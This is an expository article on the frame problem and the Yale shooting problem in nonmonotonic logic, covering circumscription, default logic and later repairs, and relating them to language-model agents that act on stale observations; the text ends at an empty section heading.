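# The Yale shooting problem and outdated beliefs in language-model agents

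## What does it mean for an agent to assume that the world stays put?

Any agent that acts over time assumes that some facts still hold while it isn't checking them. A cook who puts milk in the fridge does not keep opening the door to see whether it is still there. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied this assumption since 1969, when they planned to build machines that decide what to do by logical proof. In 1986 they ran into a well-known obstacle, the Yale shooting problem. The assumption is now a practical concern too, because assistants built on language models look things up with software tools and sometimes act on what they found after it has stopped being true. The two problems seem related, but how closely depends on what is assumed in each case about the parts of the world that nobody is watching.

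In an invented example, an assistant program with access to someone's calendar, messages and maps reads at nine that the two o'clock appointment is at a café by the harbour. It then answers some emails and orders a cab. At half past nine the other party moves the appointment to the library and edits the shared calendar entry. At ten the user asks the assistant to send a colleague directions to the appointment, and it sends directions to the café. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test world, a simulated phone with twelve apps whose contents change while the assistant works. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the assistant must correct the calendar if the friend writes back to suggest another property or time.

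Each step the assistant took was sensible. Neither answering email nor ordering a cab moves an appointment. But a machine that reasons by proof can use facts like these only if someone has written them down, however obvious they seem.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose a course of action by proving that it leads to the goal. This required a vocabulary for describing change, and theirs is still in use. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program works with a few facts about it. A *fluent* is a fact about the world whose truth can change over time, such as whether it is raining in a given place. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, so raining(x, s) is true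 exactly when it is raining at place x in situation s. An *action* leads from one situation to another, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s.

McCarthy and Hayes then tried to prove something easy: that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up their number in the phone book and dialling it. The premises included that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is listed and at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The proof failed because the premises place the other person at home, and the telephone in the caller's possession, only in the first situation. The dialling happens in a later situation, after the caller has looked up the number, and no premise establishes that those two facts still hold then. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof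 by adding a premise that looking up a number changes neither fact, which they admitted was "quite ad hoc".

Such an addition is called a frame axiom, and the objection to frame axioms is that there are too many of them. A domain with n actions and m fluents (facts that can change) may need almost mn. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, there are 5,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 100 pairs describe real effects and the other 4,900 each need a frame axiom. Each further fluent adds up to 50 more. The *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact.

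In the appointment case, the complete list would include "answering an email does not change where an appointment is" and "ordering a cab does not change where an appointment is". Both are true, and from them and the nine o'clock reading one can prove that the appointment is at the café at ten. The logic is sound, but the proof rests on the false assumption that only the assistant's own actions led to the situation at ten o'clock, when somebody else had acted too. The frame problem, in its original form, concerns the non-effects of actions one knows about, so an assistant with a perfect solution to it would still have sent the colleague to the café.

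An *exogenous event* is a change caused by something other than the agent's own actions. An *unobserved change* is one the agent neither made nor saw happen. A *stale belief* is one that was correct when formed but is now false because the world has changed, like the assistant's belief about where the appointment is. "Belief" here means only that the program answers and acts as if something were true.

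### Two defaults that are easy to confuse

The obvious way to avoid 4,900 statements is a general rule to assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of moving an object, which normally does not change its colour but does if the object is moved into a pot of paint. Such exceptions are endless, so the rule has to work without a complete list of them.

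The rule requires *default reasoning*, which draws conclusions that new information can withdraw. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, explain it with a student who normally meets an advisor on Thursday afternoons. The student cannot deduce that there will be a meeting next Thursday, since nothing guarantees that next Thursday is typical. But most Thursdays are, and there is no reason to think this one isn't, so the student concludes that there will be a meeting. The student withdraws that conclusion after learning that the advisor will be away all week. Logics that allow this are called *nonmonotonic*. A default conclusion can be false even if there was no mistake in the reasoning behind it.

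There is more than one way to turn "things stay as they are" into a default. The *persistence default* works fact by fact: what was true stays true unless the agent knows of something that changed it. Raymond Reiter, a logician who had already listed a "frame default" among the varieties of default reasoning in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), gave it this form in 1980:

R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

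The part before the colon is what one already believes, that x has property R in situation s. M means "it is consistent to assume". If one can assume without contradiction that x still has R after action f, one may conclude that it does. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives an example in which Alice is in a room and Bob enters from outside. An ordinary axiom about entering implies that Bob is now in the room, and the default lets one conclude that Alice is still there. To conclude that a person who was outside and did not enter is still outside, one needs a similar rule for facts that were false and stay false.

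The *minimal-change default* is a preference for whole histories that contain as few changes or exceptions as possible. John McCarthy's version starts from an ordinary axiom with an escape clause:

R₀(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → R₁(x)

If x has R at time 0 and is not abnormal, it has R at time 1. A method called circumscription then keeps only those ways of filling in the story in which the set of abnormal things cannot shrink any further. Alice again stays in the room, since nothing forces her to be abnormal.

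The two defaults are hard to tell apart over a single step, but they can disagree over two. Suppose someone knows that the appointment was at the café at nine and not at eleven, and wants to know whether it was there at ten. The persistence default works forward from nine. Nothing contradicts the appointment's still being at the café at ten, so it was there at ten, and the rule stops applying before eleven because the appointment is known not to be there then. The minimal-change default compares complete histories, one in which the appointment moves before ten and one in which it moves after. Each contains a single change that the known facts require, so the two rank equally and the default doesn't settle where the appointment was at ten.

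An open answer may well be wiser there. Elsewhere, ranking whole histories causes real problems, because a history with an added change in one place can still rank well if it keeps something stable in another. People had noticed this kind of conflict before the Yale example appeared. VAL (1985), in *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem*, an abstract that survives in McCarthy's files under its author's login name, started from the law "Generally, things remain as they were" and restated it as minimizing exceptions. This did not quite work for blocks that move on top of one another, since minimizing the exceptions in one situation could conflict with minimizing them in another. Hanks and McDermott's shooting scenario contains such a conflict, so a history with an invented change ranks among the best even though nothing unexpected happens in the scenario.

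By 1987, according to Lifschitz, researchers had tested the idea of minimizing change and found it inadequate, but nobody had tried Reiter's rule on any specific domain. Reiter's rule still fell under suspicion because the two defaults were similar.

### What a language-model agent holds on to

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model receives the longer text and produces its next step. The text that the model receives on each round is its *context*. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context of an agent A before step t as

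C = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where p is the initial prompt, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. It is a log. When the other party edits the calendar at half past nine, the entry from nine o'clock stays in the log letter for letter, and unless someone has built extra machinery for the purpose, no part of the loop goes back to correct it.

Liu and colleagues call an observation stale at step j if it is still in the context but differs from what a fresh reading of the same source would return at step j. In their example of a small web shop, the agent reads a configuration file that sets the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view, and the agent denies free shipping to an order of 60. A stale observation leads to failure when the agent treats it as current. Its presence in the context is harmless by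 itself, since the context may also contain a newer reading.

This definition does not depend on age, though others do. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a study of trimming the context, calls any observation "stale" if it falls outside a window of the most recent ones, whether or not the world has changed. The radius of the Earth is safe to reuse after a year, but in the phone world of Froger and colleagues, the clock keeps running while the model composes its reply, so a reading can go out of date before the reply is finished.

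Many agents also keep a *stored memory*, a set of notes that outlasts the conversation. The program copies selected notes into later contexts. Notes have longer to go out of date than log entries do, and updating them can go wrong. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a memory system in which a smaller model's "update" operation relabelled a note but left the old text in place.

Older AI programs used a similar strategy, which Drew McDermott named after sleeping dogs: when something happens, the program updates the data that represent what changed and leaves the rest alone. The programmer of such a system had at least decided what to update, but nobody decides whether the café entry in a context log should persist. It persists because text stays in the log by default. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, write that agents by default "assume a stationary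 context". This is a fair description of the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they apply a persistence default in Reiter's sense. Reiter's rule is conditional and gives way when contrary facts come in, and experiments are needed to test whether a language model's reliance on its log gives way in the same manner.

Training may have encouraged agents to rely on the assumption that nothing changes unless they change it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *DynaWeave* that many training environments for agents stay largely static apart from the agent's own actions. In such environments the assumption is almost always right, so an agent would have little reason to learn to doubt it.

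### Three ways to end up with a stale belief

The colleague can end up at the café for different reasons. One is that *no evidence of the change is available*. Suppose the other party has chosen the library but has told nobody and edited nothing. The assistant could reread every source it has and would find the café each time. Default conclusions carry this risk by design, so the assistant's belief is false even though it has reasoned as well as anyone could.

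In the story as first told, the assistant would have seen the library listed if it had checked the calendar again, but it did not check. The persistence default doesn't help here, because it covers only what to conclude from the information in hand, not whether to get more. Yang and colleagues build such changes into their scenarios as "silent" events, which the agent can discover only through its tools. For example, another guest books a hotel room just after the agent has confirmed that it is free. Rereading everything before every step isn't a solution either, since Cheng and colleagues count needless repeat calls as a failure too.

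Suppose now that the calendar app puts a notice of the new location into the context at half past nine, and the assistant sends directions to the café anyway. Here *evidence has arrived but the assistant does not use it*, and this time the persistence default does not justify the error. The default holds only as long as the agent knows of nothing that changed the fact, and the notice is evidence of a change. A program that followed the rule would have stopped assuming the café was the location as soon as the notice arrived.

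Whoever builds an agent's environment partly decides whether the agent is told about a change or has to look for it. In the environment of Froger and colleagues, a configurable policy selects which events reach the agent's context. By default, it passes on high-priority events and filters out background ones. One assistant can therefore be notified of a calendar edit that another would have to find by checking. Yang and colleagues also include "partial" events, which reveal only part of a change. For example, a message reading "see you at the new place" would give an assistant reason to doubt that the café is still the location, but not enough information to identify the library as the new one. An assistant that sends the old directions after reading that message has ignored the evidence it had and failed to look for the rest.

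## What goes wrong in the Yale shooting problem?

McCarthy's plan was to replace the thousands of frame axioms with one general axiom and a list of exceptions. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote axioms for a small world of blocks that one can move and paint, and stated that they solve the frame problem there. The axiom for location is

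¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) → location(x, result(e, s)) = location(x, s)

In words, block x stays where it is through event e in situation s unless that combination is abnormal. A similar axiom with a different "aspect" covers colour. Further axioms make moving a block abnormal for its location and painting it abnormal for its colour. The aspects are separate because everything is abnormal in some way, and a block that someone moves should lose the default about its location but keep the one about its colour.

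The program no longer needs the frame axioms if it can treat every combination as normal unless the axioms imply that it is abnormal, though someone still has to write down every real effect and mark it as an exception. Ordinary logic doesn't let the program assume normality in this way. The blocks axioms don't rule out that painting a block also moves it, so the program can't conclude where a freshly painted block is.

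### Circumscription and minimal models

*Circumscription* is McCarthy's method of drawing only the conclusions that are true in every model where a chosen predicate holds of as little as possible. Behind it is an everyday habit that McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), described as jumping to a conclusion: the things one can show to have a property are the only things that have it. For a single predicate P and a set of axioms A(P), the formula is

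A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [A(P′) ∧ ∀x (P′(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) ↔ P′(x))]

So P satisfies the axioms. If P′ also satisfies them and applies only to things P applies to, then P′ applies to exactly the same things as P.

The idea is easier to see with models. A model is a complete way for things to be that makes all the axioms true. A *minimal model* is one in which no exception can be removed while the axioms stay true. For example:

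Axiom: the lamp is broken or the fuse is blown.
Possible sets of faults: {lamp}, {fuse}, {lamp, fuse}.

The set with both faults is not minimal, because removing either fault leaves the axiom true. The sets {lamp} and {fuse} are both minimal, because neither contains the other. Circumscription therefore implies that exactly one of the two is faulty, but doesn't determine which.

Sets of faults are compared by inclusion, not by number. If the only alternative to a broken lamp were a blown fuse, a bad switch and a loose socket together, that set of three faults would still be minimal, because it does not contain {lamp}.

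Even for the lamp, the rule "deny every fault that you can't prove" would contradict the axiom if taken literally. The axiom proves neither fault, so the rule would deny both. Hanks and McDermott give roughly this rule as a summary of all this.

### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott tried McCarthy's proposal on a short story. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. T(f, s) means fact f is true in situation s, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation that event e leads to from s. AB(f, e, s) means f is abnormal with respect to e in s, meaning that something about e makes f stop being true. Hanks and McDermott formalized the story with four axioms.

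1. T(ALIVE, S₀)
   The victim is alive in the initial situation.
2. ∀s T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s))
   Loading the gun always leaves it loaded.
3. ∀s [T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))]
   Shooting with a loaded gun leaves the victim dead, and is an exception to the rule that the living stay alive.
4. ∀f, e, s [T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))]
   Any fact carries over through any event with respect to which it is not abnormal.

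The story then passes through these situations:

S₁ = RESULT(LOAD, S₀)
S₂ = RESULT(WAIT, S₁)
S₃ = RESULT(SHOOT, S₂)

WAIT stands for a stretch of time in which nothing of interest happens. No axiom mentions it by name, so the two authors meant every fact to stay the same through it. They wanted the logic to produce a *temporal projection*, that is, the facts that are true at the end, given the initial facts, the events and the causal rules. Any reader of the story concludes that the victim is dead at the end.

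Before circumscription, we can deduce from the axioms only that the victim is alive in S₀ and the gun is loaded in S₁. The carry-over axiom applies only where we can prove that a fact is *not* abnormal, and the axioms don't let us prove that for any fact.

### Two histories with one exception each

Circumscribing AB allows assumptions of normality wherever the axioms permit them. Suppose one makes those assumptions in the order in which the events happen.

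The axioms don't require the victim's being alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so we can assume that it isn't. The victim is then alive in S₁ by the carry-over axiom, and the gun is loaded in S₁ by the loading axiom. We can likewise assume that neither fact is abnormal with respect to waiting, so both carry over to S₂. Since the gun is loaded in S₂, the shooting axiom implies that AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂) holds and the victim is dead in S₃. This is the intended story, the fatal history. Oddly, the gun is still loaded after the shot, because no axiom makes shooting empty it.

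Working backward in time gives a different history, called the unloading history. Nothing has been decided yet, so we can assume that the victim's being alive is normal with respect to the shot. By the shooting axiom, a loaded gun in S₂ would have made it abnormal, so the gun is not loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁. By the carry-over axiom, a fact that holds before an event and not after it must be abnormal with respect to that event, so AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁) holds. This means the gun became unloaded during the wait. The victim's being alive can be normal throughout, so the victim is still alive in S₃.

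| Situation | Fatal history | Unloading history |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after LOAD | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after WAIT | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after SHOOT | dead | alive |
| Exception | AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂) | AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁) |

Every model contains at least one of two exceptions, because in S₂ the gun is either loaded or not. If it is loaded, the shooting axiom produces AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂). If it isn't, the carry-over axiom produces AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁), since the gun was loaded in S₁. The fatal history has only the first exception, and the unloading history has only the second. Neither {AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂)} nor {AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁)} contains the other set, so both are minimal. Counting exceptions instead of comparing sets would not break the tie, because each history has exactly one.

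The same argument rules out a third minimal history. For example, having the victim die during the loading adds an exception without removing any, because the shooting axiom, as written, makes a shot with a loaded gun abnormal for ALIVE even if the victim is already dead.

"One exception" refers only to the events that take place in the story. Both histories also contain AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₁), an exception for a shot that nobody took, because the shooting axiom covers every situation in which the gun is loaded, whether or not anyone fires. The comparison between models also has to let the facts in each situation vary along with the exceptions. Hanks and McDermott define a minimal model by comparing it only with models that agree on everything except the circumscribed predicate. Under that definition, a model with an early death during loading would count as minimal, because its exception cannot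 be removed while the death is held fixed. Their argument needs McCarthy's more flexible version of circumscription, which specifies which other predicates may change during the minimization.

### What follows is "alive or dead"

A conclusion follows from the circumscribed axioms only if it is true in all minimal models. The two histories agree that the victim is alive and the gun loaded in S₁, and that the victim is still alive in S₂. About S₃ they have in common only such statements as

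T(ALIVE, S₃) ∨ T(DEAD, S₃)

The only conclusion that follows is that the victim is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott write in their abstract that the inferences were not the intended ones and "in fact are much weaker".

The circumscribed axioms fail to imply that the victim dies, because they don't rule out that the gun came unloaded and the victim survived. They also don't imply that either of those things happened, though the problem is easily retold as if the logic predicted that the victim lives.

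Loading, waiting and shooting are the only events in the Yale shooting problem, and all three are known in advance. Nobody secretly takes the bullets out, though it is easy to misremember the problem that way. In the history where the gun becomes unloaded, the unloading is an invented change that produces a different list of exceptions. The logic cannot rule this change out, even though it never took place. An assistant that sends a colleague to yesterday's café makes a different error, because it has missed a real change.

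The way people tell stories justifies answering confidently that the gun is still loaded, even though guns do sometimes come unloaded. McCarthy lists "communication convention" as one of the uses of default reasoning, with the example of a person who hires someone to build a bird cage. If the bird can't fly and this matters, the customer has to say so, and a builder who hears nothing should put a top on the cage. In the same way, a narrator who knew that the gun had come unloaded would have had to mention it. The convention depends on having a narrator who reports what matters, not on how often guns come unloaded. Hanks and McDermott themselves allow that after a wait of several years, one could reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

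### Two other logics give the same result

Perhaps circumscription was simply the wrong tool. To check, the two authors put the same story into Reiter's default logic. They kept the four axioms and added a default rule for every fact, event and situation, which assumes normality wherever that is consistent:

: M ¬AB(f, e, s) / ¬AB(f, e, s)

Default logic uses *extensions* instead of minimal models. An extension is a set of conclusions that contains the axioms, is closed under deduction, and leaves no applicable default unused. The Yale theory has two. In one, the defaults for waiting apply, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired and AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂) follows, which blocks the default that would have kept the victim alive. In the other, the default that keeps the victim alive applies, so the gun cannot be loaded in S₂ and AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁) follows, which blocks the default that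 would have kept the gun loaded. Each extension is stable because the defaults it applies block the one that would contradict them.

This was a test of McCarthy's abnormalities written in Reiter's notation. Reiter's own frame default has no AB in it.

Competing extensions were already familiar. The standard example applies two rules, that Quakers are normally pacifists and that Republicans are normally not, to Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One extension makes Nixon a pacifist and the other does not, so the logic doesn't settle the question, and few people would want it to. Hanks and McDermott do not count this as a fault. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy argued that circumscription handles the case correctly, since it leaves Nixon's pacifism open but can still draw other conclusions from the same facts, such as that he is conservative.

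The Yale case surprised Hanks and McDermott because they had written only one kind of default rule. Two rules with opposite conclusions obviously conflict, but here a single rule conflicts with itself, because a chain of deductions links its use at one moment to its use at another. Unlike some conflicts between opposing rules, this one has a right answer.

How bad the outcome looks depends partly on how inference is defined. Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. Such a reasoner could choose the extension in which the gun becomes unloaded and firmly believe that the victim will survive. Hanks and McDermott rejected this view as impractical because no procedure isolates a single extension. They counted as inferred only what all extensions share, which is why the result is the harmless-looking "alive or dead".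 A less cautious definition would give either the right answer or a confident mistake, and nothing in the logic favours one over the other.

Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, where the counterpart of an extension is called a fixed point. The situation calculus wasn't the cause either. In a longer report, they used a simplified version of a temporal logic by McDermott instead, and the problem reappeared in all three default logics.

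### What the axioms leave out

The two derivations above use the same axioms and the same permission to assume normality, and differ only in where they start. A derivation that works forwards in time always makes the earliest available assumption of normality, while one that works backwards makes the latest. Anyone who reads the story works forwards without thinking about it. Set inclusion cannot express this preference, because a set of exceptions has no order in time.

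A smaller example shows the missing ingredient even more clearly. Lifschitz devised it for the blocks world, and McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, describes it. Blocks A, B and C are on a table. Action a1 is an attempt to put A on B, and action a2 is a later attempt to put B on C. A block with something on top of it cannot move, so if a1 succeeds, a2 fails:

¬ab1 → a1
a1 → ¬a2
¬ab2 → a2

Again there are two minimal models. In one, A goes onto B and B stays put, as expected. In the other, the attempt to move A fails for no reason, and B moves. The middle axiom looks as if it runs from cause to effect, but it is logically equivalent to ¬a1 ∨ ¬a2, "at least one of the two fails". Swapping the indices 1 and 2 throughout leaves the axioms unchanged, so nothing in their models can favour a1 over a2. McCarthy concluded that one must either attend to which side of the arrow a statement is on or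 use a notation that makes causes explicit.

The Yale axioms are not symmetrical in this way, but the backward derivation relies on the same weakness. It infers that the gun is not loaded from the premise that the victim's being alive is normal with respect to the shot. This is a logically correct use of the shooting axiom, but it is absurd as an account of causes, since surviving a shot does not unload a gun.

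### Did the example show that logic was the wrong approach?

Hanks and McDermott drew a broader lesson from the example. Picking out the intended history requires a preference for exceptions that come as late as possible, which Yoav Shoham had named chronological minimality. They thought that some newer formalisms could state this preference, but that anyone who did so had already decided on other grounds which conclusions to accept and was choosing an axiom to match. They wrote, "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion." They would have thought better of the circumscription axiom if it had led to correct conclusions that nobody had foreseen. In practice, they wrote, it was hard to tell what followed from such axioms in a sizable theory, and the answer might not be what anyone had intended.

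McCarthy's experience at Stanford supports part of this. He had already met an unwanted "either/or" in the 1985 draft, in an example that didn't involve time. Under the axioms, things in general normally don't fly, birds are an exception, and canaries fly unless they are abnormal in some further respect. Circumscription leaves open whether Tweety, a canary, can fly, because Tweety could be an exception to either the rule about things in general or the rule about canaries. Ranking one kind of abnormality above another gives the right answer, but McCarthy had no general method for finding the ranking, so somebody had to supply it. This is close to the complaint in the Yale paper.

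Hanks and McDermott also made the stronger claim that the logics they considered are "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". One example cannot establish that. In his letter of January 1986, preserved in the *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, McCarthy objected that their general pessimism rested on little evidence. All three logics might handle the problem with different axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects. To rule this out, one would have to find a general property of the required reasoning that logical systems lack, as researchers did when they discovered that it must be nonmonotonic. The order of time was a candidate, but the impossibility Hanks and McDermott describe concerns what set inclusion can express, and new axioms change which sets of exceptions are compared.

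The paper won a best paper award at the 1986 AAAI conference, and a revised version appeared as the journal article *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). A hostile review of that article, reproduced on the MaRDI mathematics portal, contains an argument that shows how the result depends on the axioms. If a situation consists only of whether the victim is alive and whether the gun is loaded, then waiting with a loaded gun and a living victim can lead back to the same situation, so S₂ is S₁. The exception for shooting in S₁ is then already unavoidable, even though nobody fires there. Unloading the gun during the wait adds an exception without removing one, so the unloading history is no longer minimal, and the victim's death follows.

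The argument works only on that thin notion of a situation. For McCarthy and Hayes, a situation was a complete state of the universe, so S₁ and S₂ would differ as soon as a clock ticked. The argument therefore doesn't make the original proposal work, but it does count against the "inherently incapable" claim. The reviewer added that people who verify computer programs already knew the projection problem as partial correctness and had expressed it in an ordinary monotonic logic.

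McDermott went further on his own in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which circulated in 1986 and was published in 1987. He turned against *logicism*, the programme of first writing down in logic what people know and working out later how a machine will use it. One of his central complaints was that "very few interesting inferences are deductions", a line quoted in the Stanford notes *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986). The notes reply that what matters instead is which inferences one can usefully carry out by deduction, and that this class grows whenever someone formalizes another part of the world, as geometry shows.

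Since McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic, McCarthy called McDermott's paper a "recantation". Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott, not quite seriously, to a disillusioned Communist, but conceded that he was too reasonable to fit the comparison. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the criticism but thought McDermott's despair unnecessary. For Doyle, reasoning is something an agent does, and a default is a preference for making a certain assumption. Such preferences are not deductions, but one can still write them down precisely before programming anything.

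McCarthy was not worried about the shooting problem itself. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986), he reported that his group alone had produced two new formalisms that solved what people called the problem of "Fred's death" by giving earlier events suitable priority. The work had taken a few months. He added that McDermott could no doubt come up with new problems, and might be lucky enough to find one that took years to solve.

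## How was the anomaly repaired, and at what cost?

Comparing sets of exceptions cannot distinguish the history in which the victim dies from the one in which the gun becomes unloaded, so a repair has to give the logic more information. The earliest repairs used the order of events in time. Later ones made exceptions depend on the state of the world instead of the sequence of events that led to it, or stated causes explicitly. With any of these repairs, the logic gives the correct result that the victim dies, but the repairs differ in which other stories they get wrong and in how much someone has to know and write down beforehand.

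### Postponing exceptions

*Chronological minimization* is a preference for histories in which exceptions to persistence come as late as possible. Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, turned this into an exact comparison. Time runs in numbered moments, and a "clipping" is a moment at which some fact stops being true. History M₁ is at least as good as history M₂ if every clipping in M₁ meets one of two conditions:

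- M₂ contains the same clipping, or
- M₂ contains an earlier clipping, possibly of another fact, that M₁ lacks.

M₁ is strictly better if it is at least as good as M₂ but M₂ is not at least as good as M₁.

In Kautz's version of the story, the victim is alive and the gun is loaded at moment 1, someone fires at moment 3, and the effects appear at moment 4. Firing also empties the gun, so the fatal history has two clippings at moment 4, one of ALIVE and one of LOADED. The unloading history has only one, of LOADED at moment 2. The fatal history is at least as good as the unloading history because, for each of its clippings, the unloading history has an earlier one that the fatal history lacks. The unloading history is not at least as good as the fatal history, because the fatal history has neither the clipping at moment 2 nor any earlier one. The fatal history is therefore preferred, even though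 it contains more changes.

Lifschitz (1986), in *Pointwise Circumscription*, got the same effect by testing exceptions one at a time. A history fails the test if an exception could be deleted at a single point, where a point is a combination of a fact, an event and a situation. A separate formula specifies what else may change to make room for the deletion, and here it permits changes only at later points. The unloading history fails because we can delete AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁). The gun then stays loaded, and a new exception appears later, at the shot. In the fatal history, we cannot delete AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂) because everything earlier, including the loaded gun, has to stay as it is, so that history passes.

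Yoav Shoham instead minimized how much is known about each situation, again starting with the earliest. Hanks and McDermott reported that, for a restricted class of theories, this leaves exactly one chronologically minimal model. Shoham's journal article on the method, *Chronological ignorance*, appeared two years later, in 1988.

These results soon showed that logic can state the preference. Kautz wrote it as its own circumscription formula. In his *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986), McCarthy offered another formula for Shoham's version and remarked that he could translate every idea of this kind that he knew of, though doing so required higher-order logic, which can make statements about all predicates at once.

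The preference for later exceptions has worse problems. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) describe a variant they call the murder mystery. Nobody knows whether the gun is loaded at the start. Someone fires it at the victim and then waits, and at the end the victim is dead. People would conclude that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. Under chronological minimization, he survived the shot and died during the wait, because that puts the exception later. Preferring *early* exceptions would place the death at the shot, but it still would not show that the gun was loaded, because a death from an unloaded gun would count as just another exception.

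Another variant, in which the victim is a turkey, comes from a set of test stories by the Swedish researcher Erik Sandewall, which Schubert (1994) went through in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*. If the turkey can hear, it hides when someone loads the gun, and the shot cannot kill it while it is hiding. Nobody knows whether it is deaf, so the right conclusion is that it ends up either deaf and dead or hearing and alive. But hiding is an early change, and a method like Kautz's prefers later ones, so it concludes that the turkey must be deaf without any evidence about its hearing.

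Kautz also found that the preference for later changes can postpone a change forever. If we know only that a fact will end some day, then for every history there is a better one in which it ends later, so no minimal model exists. Giving the unknown moment its own name prevents this. He was more worried about the case of a car found missing from a parking lot, where his method gives an unreasonable answer about when the car vanished. He thought that time works as a guide because causes come before their effects, and that solving the problem would require a richer theory of causation.

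Chronological minimization is therefore safest when all the information is about the start of the story and the actions in it. If some of the information is about how things turned out, the rule can explain the outcome wrongly.

### Making an invented change useless

The hostile review of Hanks and McDermott's article had pointed out that the unloading history is no longer minimal if waiting leads back to the same situation, and Baker and Ginsberg developed a similar idea into a general method. The original axioms treat shooting straight after loading and shooting after loading and waiting as different cases, each with its own possible exception, so emptying the gun during the wait removes an exception at the later shot. In Baker and Ginsberg's view, this approach minimizes over sequences of actions, when what matters is the state of affairs in which an action takes place.

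They describe a state by a list of values, called a state vector. The shooting story needs four: [alive, loaded], [alive, unloaded], [dead, loaded] and [dead, unloaded]. Two axioms connect vectors to situations:

ab_s(a, f, s) ∧ describes(s, v) → ab_v(a, f, v)
describes(s(v), v)

The top axiom counts an exception against vector v if action a is abnormal for fact f in situation s and v describes s. The bottom axiom guarantees that every vector v describes some situation, named s(v). The logic then minimizes ab_v and lets all the other predicates vary.

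Some situation now has a live Fred and a loaded gun, whether or not the story ever reaches one. A shot there would kill him, so every model contains

ab_v(shoot, alive, [alive, loaded])

Loading produces unavoidable exceptions in the same way, for the states in which the gun is unloaded. For the gun to come unloaded during the wait, a model would also need

ab_v(wait, loaded, [alive, loaded])

In the original axioms, adding the exception for the gun becoming unloaded removed the exception at the shot. After the repair, the exception for shooting Fred with a loaded gun stays in every model, whatever happens to the gun in this story. The unloading model therefore has all the exceptions of the fatal model and one more, so ordinary set inclusion is enough to reject it.

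Baker had already reached the result by another route in 1989, and treated it more fully in 1991. In Hanks and McDermott's argument, waiting in S₁ leads to one particular situation, S₂, and the logic may vary which facts hold there. It can therefore avoid the exception at the shot by making the gun unloaded in S₂. Baker instead let the Result function vary, so that the logic could change which situation waiting leads to, and assumed that every consistent combination of facts has its own situation. Even if waiting leads to a situation where the gun is unloaded, there is still another where it is loaded and a shot would kill, so the exception at the shot remains. Supposing that the gun is unloaded during the wait again adds an exception without removing any.

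This approach also solves the murder mystery. If the gun was loaded, Fred's death at the shot is an exception that every model already has. If he died during the wait, or from a shot with an unloaded gun, the model needs another exception. So the logic implies that the gun was loaded, without a rule about whether changes happen early or late.

The method adds a catalogue of possible states to the preference for few changes. Baker and Ginsberg admit that having to supply this catalogue is fairly restrictive. A vector must determine every fluent in the situation. If a gun has a safety catch and the vector leaves it out, the method treats two states in which a shot has different effects as the same state.

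The guarantee that every vector has a situation can also make the axioms contradict each other. In a world of blocks, for example, no situation fits a vector that puts two blocks in the same place. Baker and Ginsberg therefore restrict the guarantee to consistent vectors, and have the logic minimize "inconsistent" before anything else. Moves can fail in their blocks world, so the logic also has to minimize failed actions before it minimizes changes. Otherwise it could eliminate all change by assuming that no action ever succeeds. Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) adds a section on the need for domain closure axioms, which state that the things already named are the only ones that exist.

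### No change without a cause

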